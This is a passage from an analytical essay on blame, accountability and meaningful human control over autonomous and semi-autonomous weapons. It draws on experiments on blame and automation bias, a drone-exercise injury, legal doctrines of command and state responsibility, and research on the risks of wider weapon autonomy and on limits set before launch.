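Edmond Awad and colleagues asked the public about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to override. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore its manufacturers. He thought regulators might have to correct for this.

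The finding matters for weapons with a human on the loop. If such a weapon picks the wrong target and its supervisor fails to stop it, both have made a mistake, and Awad's participants blamed the machine less in such cases. But they were judging hypothetical road accidents, and a military board, which has technical experts and more time, may judge differently.

"AI in the Sky" (2019), by Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz, reports three surveys in which participants read about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would put a child's life at risk, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Seventy-two per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51 per cent about the drone. Among those who were, more than 80 per cent said the pilot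 or machine should launch the strike.

These participants held people and machines to the same standard beforehand but blamed them differently afterwards. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference largely disappeared with the machines. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command. The pilot's superiors had approved the strike, which helped excuse a pilot who launched it, but participants did not readily extend that excuse to a machine.

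If armed forces judge their people in the same way, an operator who doubts an approved target has a personal reason not to object. But the result comes from one scenario, in which most participants thought launching was right. It might reverse if the vehicle on the screen were more likely to be a harvester than a tank.

### An injury during a drone exercise

An accident off the Texas coast shows how early a dispute about blame can begin. Reuters reports that on 12 May 2026 a Romanian navy official caught her hand in the propeller of a V-BAT, a military drone that takes off and lands vertically, during a training exercise run by its American maker, Shield AI. The propeller severed two of her fingers and fractured a third. The accident involved no targeting decision, so it is evidence about blame but not about autonomous attack.

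Shield AI said the cause was "a violation of established safety procedures, not … a product defect", but did not say what the violation was. Romania's defence ministry said it was still investigating and that it was too early to assign fault.

A V-BAT had caused a similar injury before, when it partly severed the fingers of a U.S. Navy official during a test. The company then fitted new landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. A sticker works only if people notice and obey it. Even if the Romanian official did break a rule, investigators should still ask whether a guard or an automatic cut-off could have protected her hand, because a breach of procedure and a poor design can both contribute to the same injury.

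Former employees made broader allegations. Two people with knowledge of the matter said crashes destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet over 18 months. A former product manager alleged in a whistleblower complaint that the company had falsified or removed data in its internal accident reports and dismissed him for raising safety concerns. The company says his claims lack merit, its safety record is strong, and customers have had only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025.

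None of these allegations explains the injury, because an aircraft can crash often and still have a safe propeller. But they are a reason not to rely on the company's account alone. Shield AI ran the exercise, made the aircraft and has contracts to protect, so it benefits if the injury is blamed on a person's conduct.

### What blame can improve

There is a good case for holding operators and commanders to account, because people who expect to explain their decisions tend to check them more carefully. In an experiment on automation bias published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer unreported problems.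 However, they had other instruments to check, so extra care could reveal the aid's mistakes.

Accountability also gives victims an answer. Someone who has lost a child to a drone may want to hear from the officer who sent it, and a statement that the software misclassified an object is a poor substitute. Accountability can deter reckless launches as well, because a commander who expects to face a court after sending a weapon into a crowded town has a reason to choose another time or another weapon.

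Blame can make an operator more careful only about things the operator could have noticed, judged or stopped. In the earlier illustration, a supervisor had a 21 per cent chance of stopping a mistake. If fear of punishment raised the chance of noticing the mistake from 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of stopping it would rise to 27 per cent. For a munition with no radio link, that chance would stay at zero because the supervisor would have no way to intervene.

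It follows that punishing people for accidents they could not have prevented does not make them more careful. Suppose that careless crews would allow 100 wrongful attacks over a long war, and that careful crews would stop 30 of them. In the other 70, the display gives no sign of a mistake or there is no time to act. An army could adopt either of two policies:

- It punishes the crew after every wrongful attack. Careless crews face 100 punishments and careful crews face 70.
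- It punishes only crews that could have stopped the attack. Careless crews face 30 punishments and careful crews face none.

Crews avoid 30 punishments by taking care under either policy, so the harsher one gives them no additional reason to be careful. It may also lead careful people to avoid the job, refuse to use the weapon or conceal what happened, because it gives them a reason to do so. Its one advantage is that nobody has to prove which attacks were preventable, which can be difficult.

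The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that liability without fault affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. The effect on the amount of activity is useful when liability falls on the people who decide how many weapons to launch and where, but it is mostly wasted on a crew that decides neither.

People also need to know the standard they will be judged by. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI system. The commander did not build the system and cannot fully check it. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet set out the standard for such a decision. If the strike went wrong, an inquiry would judge the commander by a standard that published doctrine had not set out beforehand.

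### The side effects of misplaced blame

Critics of blame say that it leads people to hide faults, and the best evidence for this comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, but protected them from punishment for what they reported, except in cases such as gross negligence. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, said that it received more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The protection does not explain the whole increase, because reporting was also compulsory. The increase does not show that accidents fell, but it suggests that the old system had missed most of what went wrong.

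People may also protect themselves by being overcautious. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for negligent treatment but their family members could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who could be sued apparently did more than their patients needed. A weapon crew might similarly refuse to fire an interceptor even when the danger was real. Commanders did something similar after the Patriot accidents, when they took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence.

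The opposite reaction is to approve whatever the machine recommends, because the operator can then blame the machine. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested whether jurors would judge doctors more leniently for following an AI system's advice. They gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended a treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. The experiment shows that people who fear blame have a reason to agree with the machine, but it did not measure how often they do so for that reason.

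Misplaced blame may also leave design flaws in place, because an organisation that has punished someone can consider the matter closed. The air defence cases are mixed evidence. The Navy repaired the Gettysburg's systems after relieving its captain. The IFF faults known before the Patriot accidents went unfixed when there was no one to punish.

### Holding commanders to account

Command responsibility avoids some of these problems by focusing on the person who decides how to use the weapon. Under this doctrine, commanders are liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer, proposes defining meaningful human control in the same terms. Commanders would need to understand a weapon's abilities and limits, restrict at least where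 and when it operates, and be able to investigate if it does something unexpected.

Miller uses the duty to investigate to answer an objection from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. She pointed out that a commander might take every reasonable precaution and the weapon might still do something wholly unforeseeable, in which case nobody would be liable. Miller replies that this can happen only once. After the first accident, the commander must find out what went wrong and prevent a repeat. If it does happen again, the commander can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

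Excusing a fault the first time, but not when it is repeated, is sensible if people can identify the fault. But if an army launches 100 weapons with the same software on the same night, the "first time" could be 100 wrongful attacks. It is also unclear what counts as a repetition. Suppose a weapon attacks a harvester, and engineers correct that mistake. If it later attacks a mobile crane, the commander may say that this is a new fault.

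Investigators must also be able to find the cause. Miller accepts that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out why a complex AI system acted as it did. If investigators cannot do so, he says, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. This is the most valuable part of his proposal because it calls for caution when the cause is unknown, rather than letting people use their ignorance as an excuse.

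Command responsibility is also legally difficult to apply to autonomous weapons, because the doctrine developed to deal with subordinates who commit crimes, and a weapon cannot commit one. Prosecutors may do better to charge the commander directly with a reckless attack, where the law allows it.

In "Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems" (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that people who design or deploy an unpredictable weapon can take moral responsibility for it only by making a "moral gambit", which means going ahead in the hope that nothing unforeseen will happen but agreeing to be held responsible if it does. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque, except that Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit is permissible only for non-lethal weapons. They therefore close the responsibility gap for lethal weapons by ruling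 those weapons out. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain why a volunteer's willingness to take the blame should matter to the people the weapon may kill.

### Making the state pay

A state can be liable even if no individual is guilty. Gaeta explained that state responsibility requires no proof of intent, only a violation of international law attributable to the state. An ordinary malfunction would not excuse the state. It would have to prove that the event was completely unexpected and that no reasonable precaution could have prevented it. Otherwise it would owe full reparation, including compensation. The weapon's autonomy makes little difference. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, note that a state answers for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

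The existing rules still leave many victims without compensation, because an attack that kills civilians by honest mistake may not violate the law. Crootof's "war torts" address this. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can claim compensation. In 2016 she proposed that states pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when nobody had committed a war crime. She later extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks, and to weapons of every kind.

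War torts would rightly put pressure on governments. A government that had to pay for each wrongful death would have a reason to test weapons better, restrict where they operate and launch fewer of them. It could not avoid paying by blaming a sergeant. But rich states might treat the payments as a cost of war, and families could receive compensation without learning who made the decision.

Enforcement is the larger problem. Nayak and colleagues examined 11 cyber operations that investigators had attributed to states and found almost no legal consequences or compensation. One, the 2017 NotPetya attack, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Wreckage from physical weapons may be easier to trace, but a state that denies responsibility for malware may also refuse to pay for a drone strike.

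### Reporting without punishment

Compensation and punishment come after the harm, whereas non-punitive reporting is meant to reveal faults earlier by protecting people who admit mistakes or describe near misses. It should not protect someone who attacks civilians on purpose or ignores an obvious warning. The Danish law had a comparable exception.

The U.S. Air Force separates safety investigations from disciplinary ones after aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses that their statements will stay confidential and will not lead to punishment, while a separate board collects evidence for legal and public use. Armies could investigate accidents involving autonomous weapons in the same way. A crew member could then tell the safety board that he had approved ten targets without looking at them, which he would be unlikely to tell a prosecutor.

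Confidential reports do not give victims an answer, so they cannot replace the other arrangements. Nor can they reveal a mistake that nobody noticed.

Better records would help both boards. The Cove's article suggests that after any strike recommended by AI, units should record which model they used, its confidence level, what people did to verify the target and whether there were doubts about the training data. For a munition that selects its own target, the unit would have to make the record before launch and include the software version, the permitted area and what the crew knew about civilians there. Investigators could then distinguish a crew that ignored a warning from one that never received it, even if nothing was left of the weapon.

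## What happens when the system is given more autonomy

After an accident with a supervised weapon, some people conclude that the person was the least reliable part of the system and that the machine should do more of the work. "More autonomy" can refer to two different changes, and whether it weakens human control depends on which one they mean.

More autonomy sometimes means that a weapon performs a fixed task better. Engineers might give an anti-tank weapon a camera that can tell a harvester from a tank, or an autopilot that stays on course when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The commander still sends the weapon to the same field, for the same half-hour, against the same type of target, and can foresee the result more easily.

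More autonomy can also mean that the weapon has a wider choice of targets, a larger area to search and more time. The same weapon might search a whole province for three days and attack lorries and radars as well as tanks. The result is harder to foresee because choices that the commander used to make now depend on the software and on what the weapon encounters.

In practice, better performance often leads to wider freedom, because an army that buys a better recogniser will want to send it further.

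### Why armies want it

Jamming is the most immediate military reason to give drones more autonomy. Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. A drone without a radio link cannot be jammed in this way and does not reveal where its operator is. Both armies also keep a person in control by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

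Crews are also short of people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. If drones could not share crew members, 100 attacking at once would need 300 to 600 people, many of them within reach of enemy weapons.

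Some attacks come too fast or involve too many weapons for people to assess each one. In the earlier time budget, doubling a missile's speed left a ship's crew no time to decide. Large numbers can have the same effect. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day.

Hepworth and colleagues, who prefer command to control, also object that meaningful human control implies micromanaging machines. The strict reading, which requires a person to take part in every engagement, does imply this, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not.

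### Arkin's moral case

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the law of war more consistently than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he starts with human misconduct, citing a U.S. Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Fewer than half agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported mistreating noncombatants or unnecessarily damaging their property.

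Arkin gives several reasons why a machine might do better:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot.
- It feels no anger and has no dead friends to avenge.
- It would not distort new information to fit what it expected, as the crew of the Vincennes did.
- It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.
- It could record and report crimes by the soldiers it works alongside.

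Arkin's proposed design places an "ethical governor" between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor allows an attack only if the mission's orders call for it and it satisfies constraints that programmers have taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. His standard is that the machines commit fewer violations than human soldiers do in the same circumstances. He expected them to work beside soldiers in narrow roles, and he has supported a moratorium on their use until they meet that standard.

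The argument is persuasive for crimes that come from rage or panic, but weaker for mistakes of fact, because the governor can only apply its rules to the description it receives. If the recogniser labels a harvester as a tank, the governor will treat it as a lawful target and permit the attack. The machine will also consistently carry out criminal orders if someone has changed its constraints, whereas some soldiers would refuse.

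Even if Arkin is right, he has argued only that robots could perform a fixed task better than soldiers. A robot that clears one building more lawfully than a frightened squad would be a real improvement, but this would not show that anyone should let it patrol the city for a week.

### How freedom multiplies mistakes

A simple formula shows how a more accurate weapon can make more mistakes:

- expected mistaken attacks = civilian objects met per km² per hour × area in km² × hours × error rate

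The error rate here is the share of civilian objects that the weapon mistakes for targets. Suppose a weapon meets two civilian objects per square kilometre per hour. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes a weapon that can attack repeatedly.

- A search of 10 km² for half an hour with a 2 per cent error rate gives 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.2 mistaken attacks.
- A search of 100 km² for three hours with a 1 per cent error rate gives 2 × 100 × 3 × 0.01 = 6.

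Engineers have halved the error rate to 1 per cent, but the wider search still raises the expected number of mistaken attacks 30-fold, from 0.2 to 6. To keep that number at 0.2, they would need to cut the error rate to one in 3,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 9,000 encounters with civilian objects without a mistake to support that rate, compared with about 150 for the original 2 per cent.

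The formula may understate the problem, because the error rate may rise as the area grows. A wider search is more likely to take the weapon into conditions that nobody tested. Scharre writes that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

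A defender of wider freedom can object that the formula counts only mistakes, while a wider search also finds more tanks. The relevant measure may be mistakes per tank destroyed. If tanks and civilian vehicles were spread evenly, area and time would cancel out of that ratio, and halving the error rate would halve the civilian harm for the same military result.

But tanks are not spread evenly, and commanders choose small areas because they have reason to expect tanks there. Suppose the 10 km² contain five tanks and the surrounding 100 km² only eight, and that the weapon destroys them all. It then makes 0.04 mistaken attacks per tank destroyed in the narrow search and 0.75 in the wide one. The objection is stronger where the army would otherwise have used artillery or less accurate weapons across the same wide area. So it matters whether autonomy replaces other attacks or adds attacks where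 and when the army would not have made any.

Two existing anti-radar weapons differ in how long they can search for a target. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, at least 33 times as long. In Scharre's hypothetical, where both weapons use the same seeker and it fails in the same way, the Harpy is more likely to find a wrong target to attack, even though it can attack only once.

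The commander's decision also becomes more general. Someone who fires a HARM can consider whether that particular radar stands beside a school, while someone who launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable.

### What automation does to the crew

The formula leaves out the people who are supposed to correct the weapon. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to examine how people in that role perform as automation increases. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over later stages.

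Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 that every increase went with a lower one. The averages were:

- +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, from 16 experiments;
- −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over, from nine;
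- −0.24 for how heavy people felt their workload was, from 12;
- −0.29 for situation awareness, from 11.

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Bainbridge had predicted it three decades earlier. It looked strongest in six experiments in which the automation chose actions as well as analysing information, where the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. A weapon makes the same shift when it goes from pointing out tanks to choosing which one to attack. However, only two of those six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a design rule. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the results behind the averages varied considerably between experiments.

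A recent experiment found part of the same pattern. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software found the conflicts and resolved them by moving one of the aircraft. The software missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups. The students with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

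That software failed one time in five, so the students had good reason to keep checking it. A crew whose weapon fails one time in 1,000 has much less reason to check, and the experiment does not show how quickly such a crew would react.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that compared manual operation, partial automation and full automation on a simulated weapon task. With partial automation, a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, and tracking was least accurate when they did everything by hand. The study recommends that pilots keep the final decision, on grounds of performance rather than ethics.

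The main contrary result comes from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which tested experienced operators on realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. Researchers who defend the lumberjack effect replied that the study's limitations should temper its conclusion that the effect does not apply to complex work. In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can deduce performance in a complex system from such data, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

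Plant operators train for years and work in teams with written procedures, so their results may apply better to the crew of a well-run warship than to a soldier with a few weeks' training on a drone. Neither side's evidence comes from crews supervising autonomous weapons in combat, so an army cannot assume that more automation will make its crew worse at handling failures, or that training will prevent this. To find out, it has to make the weapon fail in exercises and measure how the crew responds.

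### A faultless machine can still be a poor partner

More autonomy can cause trouble even when the machine makes no mistakes. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 24 students in Delft each play a simple computer game with a software partner. Each pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The researchers programmed the software partner to carry out its tasks perfectly and remember everything it had seen.

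Each student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered each of the partner's steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The next level combined some of these steps into one command. At the third, the student could tell the partner to find or deliver a block of a given colour, and the partner chose where to look. At the highest, the student gave a single command and the partner did the rest. It reported when it had completed a task, but not what it had seen or planned to do.

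As autonomy rose, the students gave fewer commands and found the partner less demanding, but they found it harder to tell what the partner was doing and predict what it would do next. At the highest level, both players spent more time carrying blocks of the same colour, and the partner blocked the student's way into rooms far more often than at any other level. Players lost only ten blocks in all the games, five at the highest level and three at the lowest.

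Teams finished fastest on average at the third level, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83 per cent of the students. With four levels, chance alone would give 75 per cent on average, and would give 83 per cent or more about a quarter of the time. The evidence that students coordinated less well is stronger than the evidence that their teams became slower.

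The students preferred the third level. Sixty-three per cent thought their team performed best at that level, compared with 17 per cent for the highest level, and one explained that the partner was "automatic, but still have control".

The highest level might have worked much better if the partner had shared its information. The researchers deliberately left this out to see what would happen, so their result points to a risk in autonomy without coordination rather than in autonomy itself. A weapon unit could have the same problem. Two munitions that recognise targets perfectly might still dive at the same tank, or one might enter a valley just as friendly scouts arrive, because neither the munition nor the scouts had the other's plans.

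### Last-mile autonomy in Ukraine

The most common kind of autonomy on the Ukrainian front, last-mile autonomy, helps a weapon perform a fixed task better. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps following it through the last seconds of the attack, even if jamming cuts the link. Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use it routinely.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry claimed its forces were making ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as in January, according to Hindustan Times. In tests that month, the ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The ministry says a human decides whether to use the technology.

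The ministry's country is at war and has reasons to advertise its progress, and a count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the army launched 20 times as many AI-guided drones as in January, a tenfold rise in hits would mean that the success rate had halved. A strike also presumably counts as "successful" if it hits what the operator marked, even if the operator marked the wrong thing.

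The technology may be spreading because it makes each hit cheaper. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a guidance module from $150. The company says the module adds 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's cost and makes the drone two to five times as likely to hit its target. If so, each hit would cost 40 to 78 per cent less. The company profits from these claims, and its customers' results may vary with the weather, the pilot and the target.

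Used as described, last-mile autonomy probably strengthens human control. A person picks the target, and the software makes the drone more likely to hit it and less likely to crash somewhere else after losing its signal. The software also steers the drone only briefly, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. But a car at 40 kilometres an hour travels 200 metres in that time, so a target vehicle could reach a crowded street after the link has failed, when nobody could call off the attack. The lock could also shift from a military lorry to a bus that passes in front of it.

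Giving a drone more autonomy takes little extra equipment. As Hindustan Times points out, a drone that follows a marked target and one that finds its own may have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice of target. Apparently, no person made that choice for the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia.

It is less clear how many drones already do so. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish on a drone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the paper, it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". CSIS may be using a stricter definition in the first passage, which describes a machine that plans its own route, finds its target and chooses how to strike it. A drone can do much less than that and still meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

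### How loitering munitions gained freedom

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who made a similar argument about air defence, looked for this kind of gradual change by cataloguing 24 loitering munitions and studying their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers generally say that a human approves each attack, but Bode and Watts found it hard to tell from outside whether the design requires that approval or the user can change the setting.

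They identify three worrying developments: greater uncertainty about how people control specific targeting decisions, the use of these munitions against people and in populated areas, and possible indiscriminate effects over a wide area. The exposure formula helps explain why the choice of target matters. Few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar, but many resemble a military lorry, and most people in a town look much like a soldier out of uniform. If an army takes a design built to attack radars and uses it against vehicles or people, far more civilians and civilian objects could be mistaken for targets, even if the munition's range and flying time stay the same.

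Bode and Watts's catalogue relies on public information, including manufacturers' descriptions, which may exaggerate what a product can do. It is better evidence of how much autonomy designers are building into these weapons than of how often soldiers have used it. Bode and Watts are still right that the claim "a human approves each attack" needs checking, because a software update could suddenly make it false.

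### When opposing systems meet

Giving a weapon more autonomy makes it more likely to encounter an enemy machine without a person watching. For example, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe autonomous border patrols that could exchange fire after a misread warning shot. How far such an exchange escalates depends on how both sides' software interacts.

Suppose army A's patrol fires *a* shots for every shot it detects, and army B's patrol fires *b*. Each full round of replies then multiplies the volume of fire by *a* × *b*. If both numbers are 1.2, the factor is 1.44, and ten rounds multiply the fire by about 38. At three seconds per round, that takes half a minute. If *b* is 0.8 instead, the factor is 0.96 and the exchange slowly dies down.

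Army A might test its patrol against a simulated opponent with b = 0.8 and conclude that the patrol is safe. The real value of b is a military secret, and the enemy can change it with an update. Army A could not discover that value by testing its own software more.

A similar but harmless interaction occurred between two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen saw that both sellers were asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made commercial sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent per round, and it peaked at nearly $23.7 million before somebody noticed the problem. The sellers could correct the price because nobody had bought the book, but an army cannot undo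 an exchange of fire.

Scharre describes another way autonomy could start a conflict by accident. A Harpy does not come back, so launching one already amounts to a decision to use lethal force. A reusable drone, however, can patrol during a crisis before anyone has decided to fight. If it is free to attack, its commander may have delegated the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice of target. An attack on an enemy radar could then be unintended even if the drone identified the radar correctly.

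Little direct evidence exists on how often such escalation would occur. In a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single game with invented forces can show that experienced players find such escalation plausible, but it cannot show how likely it is.

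Slack helps most in such cases. Scharre uses the term for the time between events in which people can use their judgement or change what a system does. An army could limit how quickly its patrol may reply, or forbid it to return more fire than it has received. The army might lose a drone by replying more slowly, but that is usually a small loss compared with a war. Delay is harder to accept when the system protects a ship or a base, because people there can be killed.

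### Autonomy that stops, asks or returns

Some kinds of autonomy give people more control. Many U.S. Air Force F-16s have a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since it entered service in 2014, including some who had blacked out. The system makes one fixed manoeuvre, at a limit engineers can measure, and the pilot can override it.

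A weapon could search a wide area autonomously but request approval before it attacks. Scharre imagines a drone that hunts for radars, sends its controllers an image of each radar and its surroundings, and waits for approval before attacking. He thinks this would need relatively little bandwidth, because the drone would not have to send continuous video.

In the wider search above, the weapon mistook six civilian objects for targets and also found eight tanks. If it had to request approval for each attack, it would make 14 requests in three hours, or about one every 13 minutes. If the operator rejected 90 per cent of the mistaken requests, 0.6 mistaken attacks would remain. If the operator rejected only 21 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, about 4.7 would remain. Requesting approval therefore helps only if the operator gets good information and has time to use it.

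If jamming prevents an answer and the weapon attacks by default, all six mistakes return. If it holds fire by default, it destroys no tanks either. A reusable drone can also fly back into radio range, send its images and return with an answer. That works against a bridge or a parked vehicle, but a moving target may have gone by then.

Designers can also make a weapon stop when conditions are unfamiliar. This addresses novel situations most directly, but it relies on the runtime monitors described earlier, which can miss the cases that matter. Stopping may also be unsafe, as the Navy's idling drone boats showed. An armed munition that ends its search must still come down somewhere. For each weapon, designers have to work out which action is least harmful when the software cannot continue, and test that action as carefully as the attack.

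Adding safeguards can make a system harder to understand. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems operated within 13 seconds of the first fault, and most worked as intended. But one valve had stuck open and somebody had left another closed, and the indicators that should have shown this were faulty or hidden. In Scharre's account, the operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. A weapon that stops, changes course or returns by itself therefore needs to report which safeguard has acted and why, or its crew may respond to the wrong problem.

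## Setting limits before launch

An air force exercises much of its control over an ordinary bombing raid before the aircraft takes off. Analysts identify the target, planners choose the bomb and the approach, and a commander approves the attack. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argues that human control is spread across this whole process and does not belong only to the person who acts last. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, draws on her account.

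On this view, people can control an attack even if nobody is watching when the munition dives. But if several people share control, each may assume that another has checked something important. An analyst and a planner, for example, may each assume the other has checked the traffic on a nearby road. Boulanin and colleagues therefore insist that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where somebody has to judge the particular attack.

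### Three groups of measures

Boulanin and colleagues divide the available measures into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision, each of which reduces a different uncertainty. Together, these should make users reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where they use it and give them real influence over what it does. States disagree about how far existing law already requires such measures.

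Limits on the weapon cover its target types, search area, search duration, explosive effects and the conditions under which it must shut itself down. Restricting target types reduces uncertainty about what kind of object the weapon will attack. This works best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, because they will still be military targets when the weapon finds them. It works badly for a bridge or a lorry, which may stop being a military target when soldiers stop using it. It also fails if the recogniser misidentifies an object.

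Limits on area, duration and number of attacks do not depend on the weapon's target-recognition software. If its navigation and clock work, a munition restricted to four square kilometres for 20 minutes cannot attack anything outside that area or after that time, even if its software mistakes something else for a tank. These limits offer some protection even against faults that nobody has discovered, but the commander still cannot be sure who or what will be inside the area.

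A fail-safe makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or goes beyond its permitted area or time. This reduces uncertainty about how long a stray weapon will stay dangerous. But the weapon must first detect the problem, and it will not detect a malfunction when it misidentifies a target with high confidence.

A commander can control a weapon's surroundings by using it in an empty place or by keeping people out of the area. Navies and air forces declare exclusion zones, and armies put up barriers and warning signs. These measures reduce uncertainty about who will be near the weapon, and they help even if the recogniser is wrong. Exclusion does not protect people who miss the warning or have to cross the area anyway. Armies fenced and marked minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues write that this did not effectively reduce the risk to civilians, and in 1997 a treaty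 banned anti-personnel mines. That record is most discouraging for weapons that stay in place for years, since it is easier to keep people out of a field for 20 minutes.

Supervision reduces uncertainty about what changes after launch, because somebody can see a bus arrive and call off the attack. Boulanin and colleagues think it is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. It does not solve the problems of attention, judgement and time that supervisors face, and it requires a working link. It also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule that Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke developed for robots:

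- people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. If a munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, one munition needs three people and 20 munitions need 41. An army that wants autonomy because it is short of crews will find those staffing levels hard to accept.

The three groups can partly compensate for one another. If an enemy is likely to jam the link, for example, the commander needs a narrower target description and a stricter fail-safe. At a workshop in 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination was likely to suit every situation.

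### A search for radar vehicles

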